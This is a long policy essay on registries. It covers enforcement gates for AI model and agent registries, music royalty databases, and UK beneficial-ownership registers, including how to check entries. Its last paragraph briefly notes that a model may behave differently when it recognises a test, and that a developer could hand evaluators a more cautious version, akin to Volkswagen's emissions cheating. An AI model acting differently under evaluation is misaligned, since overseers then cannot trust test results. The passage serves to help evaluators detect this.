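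Some of the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong. A buyer cannot tell by looking at a phone that its number was copied from another device. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority advises people to check a phone's status before buying, but a copied number can pass that check. The authority warns that the phone may later be blocked and that buyers act at their own risk. Foreign visitors and Pakistanis who live abroad must apply for temporary registration to use their own phones during a short stay.

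Ahmed's *Pakistan* describes the blocking as a way both to curb illegal imports and to raise revenue. A local phone-making industry also grew in the same years, so if fewer people now buy smuggled phones, cheaper local ones may be part of the reason.

### Gates for AI models

Under the AI gates being discussed, a cloud provider could stop an unregistered training run, a customer could refuse an unregistered model, and a software platform or payment firm could turn away an unregistered agent.

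| Gate | Who can avoid it | Whom it may wrongly refuse | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Developers that use a model only in-house; people who run downloaded weights | Small developers whose models are out of scope | The registry's operator |
| Cloud providers | Owners of data centres; developers that split a run or rent abroad | Heavy users of chips who are not training a model | Cloud companies, some of which develop rival models |
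| Platforms | Agents that log in as their owners | Small firms and hobbyists | The platform, which can set a price |
| Payment firms | Agents that use their owners' cards or never buy anything | People from places without a registry | A few payment companies |

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers to enforce registration. Anyone who uses a model that qualifies for the registry would have to check that it has an entry. Customers could search a public list, and developers would get a digital certificate and a logo to display. The authorities would fine customers who failed to check, in proportion to the scale of use and, for large organisations, to turnover. McKernon and colleagues compare the duty to check with that of US pharmacies, which must verify that a prescription for controlled drugs comes from a licensed practitioner. The authorities would not pursue ordinary members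 of the public. McKernon and colleagues expect the rule to work mainly through companies that build models into phones, search engines and other software.

This is a far stronger incentive than New York's fine. A developer with $500 million in revenue, 80% of it from companies that check, would risk losing $400 million by not filing, over a thousand times the yearly fine. Large companies would also do the checking, and they already have lawyers reading their contracts.

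A missing entry would be hard for a customer to interpret, though. Suppose that companies sell 1,000 models, that 40 are powerful enough to require an entry, and that 38 of those have one. Of the 962 models without an entry, only 2 are missing one illegally. Customers usually cannot find out how much computation went into training a model, so cautious ones might buy only registered models. That would exclude 960 models that don't need an entry, most of them from smaller developers, and some of those developers might register voluntarily just to reassure buyers.

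McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee to their large clients that a model is either registered or exempt. This seems the best solution. A developer that gave a false guarantee would be deceiving a paying customer, who can sue, as well as the state. The law should protect customers who relied on such a guarantee in good faith, so that they are not fined for the developer's deception.

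The gate would also give the registry's operator more power than McKernon and colleagues probably intend. If the operator took three months to issue a number, the developer would lose three months of sales, and registration would in practice be a licence. To prevent this, the operator could issue a number automatically as soon as a form is complete and check the contents afterwards.

A rule that customers buy only registered models does not cover models that developers never sell, just as the journals' registration rule does not cover trials that researchers never submit for publication.

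### Cloud providers

A gate at the cloud provider could catch such a model much earlier. Passing New York's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million hours on the H100 chips described earlier. Cloud providers bill by the hour, so they could ask for a registry number before a customer's total reached, say, 30 million. The gate would work only with a registry that accepts entries before training begins. The registry designed by McKernon and colleagues would not require entries that early.

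The provider's bill shows how many chips a customer used but not what they were used for. A company that runs 6,400 chips all year to answer its users' questions also uses 56 million chip-hours, without training anything. Weather forecasters and drug researchers may need large amounts of computing too. Such customers could sign a declaration that they are not training a model in scope, but a dishonest developer could sign one too. The provider might be able to tell them apart from patterns of use, though close monitoring would worry customers who pay for privacy.

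A developer could easily do the first half of its training with one provider and the second half with another. If it used 28 million chip-hours at each, neither would ask for a registration number. Lowering the limit to 10 million would make this harder but would stop many more innocent customers. Providers could instead report large totals to the registry's operator, who could add them up.

The largest developers can often train in their own data centres, so they could avoid the gate, but regulators already know about them. The gate would be most useful for reaching well-funded start-ups that rent their chips, including those that New York's revenue test leaves out.

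Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing and develop AI models. If each had to examine its customers' training plans, it would learn what its competitors were about to build and could delay them by questioning their paperwork. It would be safer for the provider to send the registry a number and receive only a yes or no.

### Platforms and payment firms

Private companies have begun to set their own registration requirements for agents without waiting for a law. Digital Matters' *Salesforce Agent Registration* (2026) describes plans by Salesforce, whose software many companies use to manage customer records. Outside agents now often log in as the employee they assist, with all of that person's access. Salesforce wants each agent to have its own registered identity, which can have narrower permissions. Anyone who connects through its Model Context Protocol servers will have to register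 within three months of Salesforce announcing that the feature is available. As of mid-November 2026, it had not done so.

This gate should achieve high coverage among agents that use those servers, because they can reach them only through Salesforce. Salesforce can also apply the rule to customers in any country. But the resulting list belongs to Salesforce and covers only agents that use its software. A public registry would benefit only if Salesforce also asked for a public registration number.

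Registration will also let Salesforce charge for every successful call that an outside agent makes, though the company has not set the price. If the price were one cent per call, an agent that makes a million calls a month would cost its owner $120,000 a year. That would add far more to c than any form and, as in Pakistan, give people a reason to evade. Traditional software connections will keep their current prices, so an owner could try to pass off an agent as one, or leave it logged in as an employee. Salesforce also sells its own agents, so it could use the price to put competitors at a disadvantage.

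A payment gate would cover many more agents, since a few companies handle a large share of card payments. It would work least well on agents that use their owner's ordinary card details, because the payment firm may not know that the buyer is a machine. The firm could instead issue special credentials for agents and offer a higher spending limit or protection against mistakes only to registered agents. These benefits would not stop a determined fraudster, but they would give honest owners a reason to declare their agents.

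Outright refusal would do more damage when it goes wrong. If agents made a million purchases a day and the check wrongly refused 0.5% of them, 5,000 purchases a day would fail, some for medicines or a flight home. People whose country has no registry would fail the check every time. Under Estonia's current plan, for example, a company could not register an agent at all. Payment firms could also cut off a lawful business without going to court, a power that most legislators would hesitate to give a regulator. The law would at least need to require a reason for each refusal and another way to pay while the owner corrects the entry.

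### When to close a gate

Refusing service to the unregistered too early mostly stops honest people, but if nobody is ever refused, few people have a reason to file. Announcing a firm date may solve this. For the LEI, the announcement produced most of the filings before anybody had to refuse a trade. McKernon and colleagues would similarly delay the duty on customers until 6 to 12 months after the registry opens. During that time, a platform could warn unregistered agents and then slow them down, refusing them only once most honest owners have registered.

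The operator also needs enough capacity for the rush before the deadline. New York opened its filing portal on 10 November 2026, 52 days before its 1 January deadline. That is ample time for a handful of large developers but could be far too short for thousands of companies that deploy agents. Pakistan's automatic registration is a better model for those companies. Most of an entry could be filled in from the deployer's existing records, leaving the owner to confirm it.

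Gatekeepers should check when an entry was last confirmed as well as whether it exists. Otherwise, AI registries will probably have the same trouble with renewals as the LEI. If developers have to confirm their entries twice a year, a customer's software could look up the model with each monthly bill and warn both the customer and the developer when a confirmation is overdue. The customer would need a short grace period before it had to stop using the model, so that a hospital, for example, wouldn't lose a working system overnight because the developer missed a form.

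## One registry or several that must be joined

A customer who checks for an entry before buying has to know which registry to search. The developer may have filed in another country or under a subsidiary's name, or one registry may hold the developer's address and another its test results. The music industry has had the same problem for decades. By 2021, streaming services in the United States were holding more than $400 million that they could not match to the songwriters and publishers they owed.

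### One track, two codes

A piece of recorded music has two sets of owners. The song, meaning the melody and lyrics, belongs to its writers and their publishers, while the recording usually belongs to a record label. The song and the recording also have separate codes. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) uniquely identifies each sound recording or music video, and is managed by the record industry's federation, IFPI, and its regional agents. The International Standard Musical Work Code (ISWC) identifies the song.

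Hypebot's *Two Sides Of The Same Coin* explains the difference with Walk the Moon's song "Shut Up and Dance". The original recording, a shorter radio edit and a DJ's remix each have their own ISRC, but the composition has one ISWC that covers all three.

When somebody streams the remix, the service knows which recording it played. It owes the songwriters and publishers a "mechanical" royalty, but the ISRC does not identify the song in the recording. Somebody has to supply the link between the two codes or work it out from titles and names.

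The link is often missing because different people create the two entries, sometimes months apart. According to The MLC's *DURP Initiative*, hundreds of distributors deliver thousands of recordings to streaming services every day, and a distributor may well not know who wrote each song. PRS for Music's *Nexus metadata portal launched* describes a website where the British songwriters' society lets people check the codes and links it holds, because mistakes can delay payment.

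A song can also be on one region's lists and missing from another's. *rightsholder.io Study Reveals Major Gaps and Duplication in Global Song Registration Data* (2023) looked at songs nominated in major Grammy categories. The researchers could not find 10% of them with North American rights societies, 20% with European ones or 33% with those in Asia and the Pacific. So at least 90% of the songs were on a list somewhere, but at most 67% were on lists in all three regions. More than half had several ISWCs, although each song is supposed to have only one. The study comes from a company with a commercial interest in the problem, and some of the songs were only a few months old. But the owners of these songs, which were some of the most valuable of the year, had a strong incentive to register them, so ordinary songs are probably registered less completely.

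### The Global Repertoire Database

A single worldwide list would have closed the regional gaps. Work on such a list, the Global Repertoire Database, began in 2008. Its main backers were collecting societies, which license songs and collect royalties for their members. The 1709 Blog's *Progress on the creation of a Global Repertoire Database* (2013) lists thirteen societies that were giving the project money, knowledge and access to their own databases. The consultancy Deloitte managed the project, and nearly 100 people from nearly 30 companies were working on it. The chair of the music publishers' international confederation thought no one could argue against the database's benefits.

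Eighteen months later, the project was over. Music Week reported that the societies had fallen out over funding, after it had spent about £8 million of publishers' and songwriters' money. According to Music Ally's *PRS disappointed at Global Repertoire Database collapse* (2014), six of the thirteen societies withdrew their future funding: ASCAP in the United States, SOCAN in Canada, PRS in Britain, SACEM in France, SIAE in Italy and SGAE in Spain.

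The societies had started without settling who would control the data. An early presentation of the plan, *Global Repertoire Database*, listed governance, funding and location among the things still to define. After the collapse, PRS for Music said that it was disappointed and still believed in a single place to register songs. It wanted "broad stakeholder governance", which suggests control shared across the industry but doesn't specify whose version of an entry would be used when two societies disagreed.

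Some societies also had reasons to prefer their own databases. Music Ally noted that several rival projects were already under development. WIPO's *Online Music Licensing* describes how big publishers had begun signing exclusive deals with particular societies. SACEM, SGAE and SIAE, for example, jointly handled Universal's digital rights through a body called Harmonia. A society that competes for such deals partly on the quality of its data has little reason to pay for a database that gives its rivals the same data. All three Harmonia members were among the six societies that withdrew, but the other three did not belong to it, so this rivalry can't be the whole explanation.

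That October, the publishers' confederation still hoped for a "lite" version of the GRD, according to Complete Music Update's *Industry faces new copyright data challenge following collapse of GRD* (2014).

### A registry with a law behind it

In the United States, by contrast, the Music Modernization Act of 2018 lets a streaming service get one "blanket" licence for every song. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Periodic Review of the Designations of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2024) explains that the Act requires the Office to choose a body to run this licence, and that the streaming services pay the body's reasonable costs. The Office chose the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC). Each month the services send it their royalties and a list of the recordings they played. The MLC matches the recordings to songs in a public database and pays the songs' owners.

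Streaming services had put a quarter of a billion dollars into the MLC by June 2026, according to *U.S. Copyright Office’s Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from their trade association, DIMA. That is about 18 times what the Global Repertoire Database spent, though the MLC also has to pay out royalties. The services had delivered $4 billion in royalties by then, so running the system cost them about 6 cents per dollar of royalties. A service that withdrew its share of the funding, as the six societies did, would lose the blanket licence.

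The Act also encouraged services to hand over old royalties by limiting their liability for certain past copyright infringements if they transferred all the royalties they had failed to match since 2007. *The MLC Receives $424 Million In Historical Unmatched Royalties From DSPs* (Cantrell, 2021) reports that twenty services had sent $424 million by the deadline in February 2021. Apple and Spotify accounted for about three quarters of it. The MLC's *Historical Royalties* gives a later total of $397 million, which is lower mainly because services adjusted their payments after royalty judges settled the rates for 2018 to 2020.

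These old royalties are a good test of what a central registry can do, because the services had already tried to match them and failed. The MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead* reports that the MLC had matched $317 million, or nearly 80%, to registered songs. But it had paid out only $229 million, because nobody had claimed the remaining shares in those songs. The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026) puts total payments at nearly $236 million.

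The MLC does better with recent streams. Its *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) gives a match rate of over 83% on the first attempt for newly reported use, and over 92% for all periods since 2021. Its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* gives an average match rate for that year's distributions of 85% at first and 90% after reprocessing. Later attempts raise the rate because owners keep registering songs, so many of the unmatched songs had probably been missing from the database, not just lacking a link to their recordings.

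In February 2026, the MLC was still holding $614.9 million from the new system, about 15% of all the royalties it had processed, even though it had matched 92% of the royalties to songs. Of the money it held, $328.2 million had not been matched to any song. Another $260.5 million was for songs it had identified but whose owners had not claimed all the shares, and it was withholding the remaining $26.2 million because of disputes or for other legal reasons.

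These percentages measure money, and the share of recordings matched could be much lower. More than 95% of the unmatched recordings have earned less than $1 each, with an average of 5 or 6 cents. It makes sense to pursue the valuable recordings first for royalties. An AI registry could likewise weight its coverage by number of users, but a model with few users may still be dangerous.

Even the total owed can be uncertain. The MLC's dashboard shows it has paid out more than 100% of royalties from 2007 to 2012, because Spotify handed over only its own estimate of what it still owed. When the Copyright Office renewed the MLC's designation in 2026, the Office's recommendations covered disclosure of match-rate data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation*.

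The law also limits how long the MLC can wait for owners to appear. *Market Share Distributions* explains that from April 2027 the MLC will start dividing unclaimed royalties among songs that earned royalties in the same month. Publishers with well-registered catalogues will then gain a little from other people's missing entries, which gives them less reason to help find the owners.

The MLC had an easier task than the Global Repertoire Database because it covers one kind of royalty in one country, and a legislature could require streaming services to report and pay. The societies behind the Global Repertoire Database had to agree among themselves, and each could leave when it was asked to pay.

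### What gets lost between two lists

Splitting information between registries reduces coverage when their records can't be linked. Suppose one registry names the person responsible for each AI model and another holds the model's test results. Each includes 80 out of 100 models, and whether a model is in one has no bearing on whether it is in the other. Then 64 models are in both. If only half of those have a shared code, the code can link the responsible person to the test results for just 32 of the 100 models.

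| Where the model is | Models | What a user can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists, with a shared code | 32 | The responsible person and the test results together |
| Both lists, without a shared code | 32 | Each separately, with no sure sign that they concern the same model |
| First list only | 16 | The responsible person |
| Second list only | 16 | The test results |
| Neither list | 4 | Nothing |

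A user who only wants to know whether a model is on any list can find 96 of the 100. But an investigator who has a worrying test result and needs to know whom to call can go straight from one entry to the other for only 32. A different assumption about overlap would change that number little, because two lists of 80 must share between 60 and 80 models, which puts the number with a shared code between 30 and 40.

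Adding codes for every model the registries had in common would double the 32 to 64. Raising each registry's coverage to 90% without adding codes would increase the number only to about 40. Even two complete lists would reach only 50 if half the codes were still missing. But each operator's coverage figure would look excellent, and perhaps neither operator would feel responsible for linking the lists.

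Missing codes also make it hard to catch people who have not filed. Of the 80 models on the first list, 48 have no link to the second, but only 16 of those are actually missing from it. A regulator who accused all 48 registrants of failing to file would be wrong about 32 of them.

Merging the two lists can instead overcount the models. If an operator removed duplicates only where the codes matched, the merged list would have 128 entries for 100 models. The operator might announce complete coverage when 4 models were missing and 32 appeared twice.

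Software can try to match the rest by name, as the MLC does with songs. This is risky for AI models, whose versions often have very similar names. A false match could attach one version's test results to another, which may be worse than having no link.

### New York, the EU and China

The main AI filings would be harder to join than the two lists in the example because they list different kinds of things.

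| | New York | EU notifications | China's generative AI filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | A company | A model and what its provider later makes from it | A service, with related models often under one name |
| Who must file | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Providers of services that could influence or mobilise the public |
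| What the public can see | A list of developers without their contacts, from 2027 | A list of models, not yet published | Approved filings without the safety documents |

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, runs a chatbot on it in China, and sells access to it in Europe and New York. The Chinese regulator would have an entry for the chatbot under its Chinese name. The European Commission would have a notification about the model, perhaps from a subsidiary in Ireland. New York would have no record, because the model is below its threshold. An outsider comparing the public lists could not tell that the Chinese chatbot and the European model used the same weights, or whether the company had broken New York's rules by not filing.

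The two computation thresholds allow a check in one direction. Any model above 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25, so a developer on New York's list that sells its frontier model in Europe should have notified the Commission. If the Commission found no notification, it would have good reason to ask why, though there are lawful explanations, such as the later deadline for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. The check doesn't work in reverse, because a model between the two thresholds requires an EU notification but no entry on New York's list.

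China's filings do not allow such a check because the duty to file does not depend on computation. A small chatbot may have a Chinese entry even if it is far below both Western thresholds, and a huge in-house model may not have one.

Company records are the easiest to join, because all three authorities could ask for a Legal Entity Identifier. Subsidiaries have their own codes, so the authorities would also need to ask for the ultimate parent's code. Joining model records would take more work, because New York's office would first have to add a list of models to its form.

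### Three ways to connect governments

Governments could create one international registry, accept one another's entries, or keep separate registries that share a code and a few basic fields.

One international registry would be simplest for its users. Developers would file once, and customers anywhere would have one place to look. But governments would have to agree on what to list, what to keep secret and who could change the rules, and they would have to keep funding it. Charging developers for the cost, as Congress charged the streaming services, would make the registry less likely to collapse if a few governments left. However, no world legislature can impose such a charge, so each country would have to pass its own law, which it could later repeal.

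Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle. The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed would describe how each developer protects the key components of its models. A database of these descriptions shared between countries would be very useful to a thief, and a government that suspected another of stealing models would be unlikely to contribute to it. McKernon and colleagues instead recommend national registries that conform to international standards and that governments run directly, with little outsourcing.

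Under mutual recognition, a developer that had filed in one country would not have to file again in another. This would reduce paperwork, which matters most for small developers, but each government would have to trust the other's definitions and checks. If the EU accepted a New York statement in place of its own notification, the Commission would learn who owned the company but not how much computation its models had used. It would also receive no entry for any model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

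Developers could also choose the laxest registry. Suppose one country checks its entries carefully, so that 95% are true, and another checks so little that only 70% are. If developers divide evenly between the two, about 83% of all entries are true. Developers with something to hide will prefer the second country, and the overall share of true entries falls towards 70% as others follow to save trouble. The careful country can prevent this only by inspecting the other's entries, which removes much of the saving.

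Mutual recognition therefore suits governments that already have similar rules and some trust in each other's officials. New York has adopted California's revenue test, which would make recognition between those two states fairly easy if California set up a similar registry. Recognition would be much harder between the EU and China. Governments could also recognise only part of an entry. For example, the Commission might accept another registry's record of a company's address and owners but insist on its own figures for computation.

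Separate registries with a common identifier would require the least trust between governments, because none would have to believe another's entries. Each government would keep its own law, thresholds and secrets. For every released model, each registry would publish a few fields: the codes for the model and the company, the model's names, the date someone last confirmed the entry, and the numbers of any entries for the same model in other registries. A developer that made a false statement in one registry would still have to file a true one in the others.

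They would still have to agree on who issues the code. Otherwise one model could get several codes, like the Grammy songs with several ISWCs. A workable rule might be that the first registry to receive a filing for a model issues its code and every later registry reuses it. Developers would have to give the existing code when they filed again, and would face a penalty for asking for a new one.

AI registries are easier to join than music registries in one respect. A developer that files the same model in Brussels and Beijing knows both entry numbers, whereas a label that files a recording may not know the song's code. Each form would need only one more line to ask for the other entry number. A company that builds a product on another company's model would need to cite the original model's entry number. China already requires apps to show the number of the filed model they use.

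The form could also ask where the developer has not filed, and why. The Chinese company in the example would tell the Commission that its model was below New York's threshold. The statement might be false, but New York's officials would have a stated reason for the missing entry, which they could check.

Even a bare code reveals that a model exists. This does no harm once the model is on sale, but a government may not want to confirm that one of its companies has a powerful unreleased model. It would have to keep such models off the shared list, so the common identifier would be least useful for the models of greatest concern to regulators. Governments could agree to answer questions about these models privately, case by case, though that would again depend on trust.

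McKernon and colleagues hope that registries would help governments share information quickly after an unforeseen incident. If a model causes damage in several countries at once and their registries identify it by the same code, officials can be sure within minutes that they are talking about the same model. Without a shared code, they would first have to compare product names in different languages.

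## Checking that entries are true

A shared code can lead officials to the right entry, but the entry may be false. Registries of company owners have had particular trouble with false entries, because the owners investigators most want to identify have the strongest reasons to conceal their ownership.

### Britain's self-declared owners

Since 2016, UK companies have had to name their beneficial owners, legally called "persons with significant control". These are people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or control the company in some other way. Each company works out for itself who qualifies and files their names. Until March 2024, the registrar generally accepted these filings on trust, according to Companies House's *Then and now* (2025).

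By March 2018, 87% of the companies covered had named at least one owner. The registrar, Companies House, put non-compliance at about 1.5%, which mainly reflected companies that had filed nothing. Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, doubted that the rest were all telling the truth. It worked with volunteer data scientists to search the whole register for entries that were certainly or probably wrong.

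Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021) found 328 companies in circles of ownership, where, for example, company A named company B as its controller and B named A. UK law forbids circular shareholdings, so somebody had either filed a false entry or broken company law. More than 10,000 companies named a foreign company that probably did not qualify, because its home country had no stock exchange recognised by the rules. About 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old, and one had not yet been born.

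The largest group was harder to judge. About 335,000 companies declared that they had no controlling person. This can be true, for example if five shareholders own 20% each, but Companies House asked for no evidence. Global Witness looked at addresses shared by more than 100 companies. On average, 3% of the companies at these addresses made this declaration, but at one business centre in Leeds, 95% of 1,157 companies did.

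Some of these declarations were honest mistakes. When the cabinet minister Jeremy Hunt set up a property company in 2017, its first filing named no controlling person, although he and his wife each held more than 25%. His spokesman blamed an accountant's error. Others looked worse. The Ukrainian lender PrivatBank alleged that its former owners had taken $1.7 billion through fraudulent loans, most of it paid to three UK companies. The former owners denied the allegations. In 2017 all three told the register that they had no controlling person, and Reuters found no sign of them at their London addresses.

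Global Witness repeated the exercise a year later. Its *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* reports that a few kinds of suspicious entry had become rarer, but 336,224 companies now claimed to have no controlling person and 487 were in ownership circles. Outsiders had found the errors for free, but the registrar had no duty or legal power to follow them up.

Some errors are easy to prevent. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK’s public beneficial ownership register* notes that the UK form asked people to type in their nationality, which led to misspellings. Companies House later added menus and age prompts to its form for new companies. Such checks can prevent careless mistakes, but they don't stop people from deliberately entering false information.

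### Queries, removals and identity checks

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House powers to query a filing, reject it or remove misleading information from the register. According to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), staff had taken down 151,000 misused office addresses by the end of March 2026 and redacted 77,900 incorporation documents that contained people's personal data without their consent.

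When an entry names an outsider who is supposed to have confirmed it, the operator of any registry can ask that person whether they did. In one case in the report, five companies that did no real business filed accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million and named reputable accountants as their auditors without telling them. The High Court shut the companies down after an investigation, but one telephone call to the supposed auditors could have exposed the accounts on the day they arrived.

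Companies House made identity checks compulsory for directors and controlling persons on 18 November 2025. Each person proves their identity through a government website or an authorised firm, receives a personal code, and attaches it to each of their appointments. New directors had to do this before taking up their post, while most existing ones had until their company's next annual filing, so the change took a year to reach everybody.

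Some companies updated their records in advance because they expected a check. In the week before the deadline, Companies House accepted 18,500 changes of director, 68% more than at the same time in 2024.

How many people had verified their identity by the end of the year is unclear, because the year-end figures count appointments and companies, and somebody with five directorships counts as at least five appointments. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 12 million verified appointments and compliance by around 90% of live companies. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives 12.18 million appointments and 88.1% of companies on 11 November, with another 11.4% on the way to compliance or enforcement. The latest count of people is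 from the middle of the year, when Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* put the number of personal codes issued at about 4.5 million. Companies House had expected 6 to 7 million people to verify by November. If they did, each holds about two appointments on average.

*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling persons had supplied a verified identity by the end of June. Companies House had sent 983,000 warning letters by May, according to *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (Spotlight on Corruption, 2026), which puts the maximum fine at £2,000. In September, a London court fined three directors in the first prosecutions over identity verification, according to *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions* (Young, 2026).

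The identity checks also leave out limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, and the officers of companies that control others, according to Spotlight on Corruption. Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification* (2026) says the people who file the documents won't need to verify their identity until at least November 2027.

Even a perfect identity check proves only that a real person accepts the role, not that they own the shares. The true owner can pay a nominee, a stand-in whose genuine passport will pass the check. Global Witness found five listed owners who between them controlled more than 6,000 companies, and wondered whether some were nominees. The National Audit Office is now studying whether the reforms have made the register more reliable (NAO's *Reforms to Companies House*). Until it reports, the 90% is best read as the share of companies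 whose listed people exist.

### Foreign owners of British property

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain also set up a Register of Overseas Entities, where foreign companies that own British land must name their beneficial owners. Researchers from the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick tested it a year later in *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023). Unlike Global Witness, they had an independent list of what the register should cover, because the Land Registry publishes the properties in England and Wales that it knows foreign companies own.

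The two lists had no code in common, so the researchers matched them by company name, using software that allowed for typing errors and variant spellings. It found no match for 5,500 owners. To check how often the software had missed a match, they took 100 of the unmatched owners at random, left out those exempt because they had bought before 1999, and searched for the rest by hand, finding 13. After allowing for such misses, for the exempt owners and for companies that had since sold, they concluded that between 3,400 and 4,900 companies had illegally failed to register, or 12% to 17% of the foreign companies that owned property.

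Unregistered companies explained only a small part of the problem. For 109,000 of the 152,000 properties (71%), essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public, but only about 10% of properties had no matching entry. Most of the rest belonged to companies that had filed, many of them exactly as the law required. The main legal gaps, which overlap, were these:

- **Trusts.** A trustee manages property for the benefit of other people. At least 69,000 properties belonged to companies in such arrangements, and the register did not show the public who benefited. For 17,000 of them, no part of the government knew either.
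- **The 25% threshold.** About 2,300 companies, with 10,600 properties, named no owner at all. Five sanctioned oligarchs with 20% each could own a street in London without having to appear.
- **Old purchases.** Companies that bought before 1999 are exempt, because the Land Registry did not then ask where a buyer was incorporated.
- **Companies that own companies.** Over a third of registered companies named another company as an owner. Its own owners should appear on some other register, but often the public couldn't find them there.

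Some entries were worse than blank, because a searcher would see a name and stop looking. When a foreign company held a house as trustee, the register showed the trustee company's shareholders, who usually had no stake in the house.

The government objected to the researchers' test because it thought the register existed to identify the owners of the foreign company, who may not own the property, and that only officials needed to see information on trusts. By that standard, essential information was missing for 31% of properties instead of 71%. The researchers have the stronger case, since ministers had promised to reveal who owned the property. But the dispute shows that an operator can't measure whether its entries are true until it has decided what they should record. An AI registry that asks for a model's "developer" will get a true but unhelpful answer if a subsidiary released the model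 and its parent trained it.

A UK-regulated professional had to verify every entry before it was filed. Advani and colleagues cite a review that found this verification effective at checking identities but not "status", meaning whether the named person was the owner. The professional also did not have to check a claim that there was no owner to name.

The register has grown since then, from 28,897 companies in August 2023 to 33,140 in March 2026. Companies House has issued 445 penalties for failing to register, worth £23 million, or about £52,000 each, though it has reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. An unregistered company also can't easily sell, let or borrow against its property, but a company that plans to keep its property empty can put off registering. Since August 2025 members of the public have been able to apply for information on trusts. By March 2026 they had made 27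 applications, and Companies House had approved eight.

### The American and European reversals

The United States tried a confidential registry. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. FinCEN would share the information with law enforcement and, in some cases, banks. It expected about 32.6 million companies to file in 2024, the first year.

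Business groups sued, arguing that Congress had no power to demand the information. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama agreed, but the ruling protected only the plaintiffs. On 3 December, four weeks before the main deadline, a judge in Texas suspended the duty nationwide. An appeals court restored it on 23 December and suspended it again three days later. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025, but a second Texas order kept the duty on hold until February. FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March, but on that day it issued a rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report.

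The rule removed well over 99% of the expected filers. Even if every remaining foreign company had filed, the registry would have lost nearly everything investigators wanted from it. The honest companies that had filed on time had done so for nothing.

An AI registry limited to a handful of frontier developers would create far fewer opponents than a law aimed at 32.6 million small businesses, but a registry of everyone who deploys an agent might not. A registry's designers would benefit from establishing the legal authority for each field before collecting any data, because a court can suspend a reporting duty much faster than an operator can rebuild compliance.

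A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their registers of beneficial owners to any member of the public. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on cases from Luxembourg, struck down that requirement. The court held that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to private life and data protection, and went further than the fight against money laundering required. It accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on financial crime had a legitimate interest in the information.

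Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public within days of the ruling. EU legislation of 2024 lets journalists and campaigners regain access, but they have to show their interest first. Someone who already suspects a particular company can still look it up, but they would need a copy of the whole register to find a circle of companies that own one another, or a business centre where 95% of the tenants claim to have no owner. Case-by-case access therefore prevents the kind of checking that worked best in Britain, which had left the EU and was not bound by the ruling.

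### Which AI entries an operator can check

Much of an AI registry's form would cover machines and files rather than people, so its operator can often check entries against better evidence than a passport. The table sets out a reasonable scheme for checking entries on frontier models.

| Field | What to check it against | Who checks | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and contacts | Company registers, and a test call to the contact | The registry's staff | At filing, then twice a year | The name, but not the contacts |
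| Owners | Share registers and fund documents | The registry's staff, with company or tax authorities | At filing and after each change | Above a threshold |
| Training computation | Cloud bills, chip purchases, electricity use and training logs | An auditor whom the registry appoints | After training and any large retraining | In broad bands |
| Training data | Contracts, and samples of the files | The same auditor | After training | A summary |
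| Test results | A repeat of some of the tests | A government institute or outside evaluator | At each major release | Yes, except dangerous details |
| Security | Inspections and attempted break-ins | Government inspectors | Yearly, partly without notice | No |

The test call takes the least effort of any check and may be the most useful, because finding a responsible person after an incident depends mostly on whether the listed contact can be reached.

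Reported computation takes more work to check. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations, just below New York's threshold, and its cloud bills show 70 million hours on H100 chips. At 50% of the chips' peak speed, those hours could supply 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold. This doesn't prove that the developer lied, because it may have used 25 million of the hours for failed experiments or for answering customers, or its software may have reached only 32% of peak speed. Each explanation leaves traces in the training logs, which the auditor can ask for next. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud bill, so the auditor would have to start from chip invoices and electricity meters.

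McKernon and colleagues propose that developers share the results of their own tests question by question where possible. This makes checking much easier, because an evaluator can rerun a sample and compare the answers one by one. If the developer shares only a total score, a difference between its score and the evaluator's may be due to chance. For example, if a developer reports 80% on 200 questions and an evaluator gets 74% on 200 fresh ones of the same difficulty, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. With 2,000 questions in each test, it would almost never arise by chance.

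Evaluators also need to test the model that customers use. McKernon and colleagues recall that Volkswagen installed software to cheat emissions tests. A developer could similarly send evaluators a more cautious version than it sells, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators could run part of each test through an ordinary customer account, so that the developer would not know which requests came from them. A model used only in-house has no customer accounts, so evaluators would have to visit the developer's premises and compare the files in use with the files they tested.

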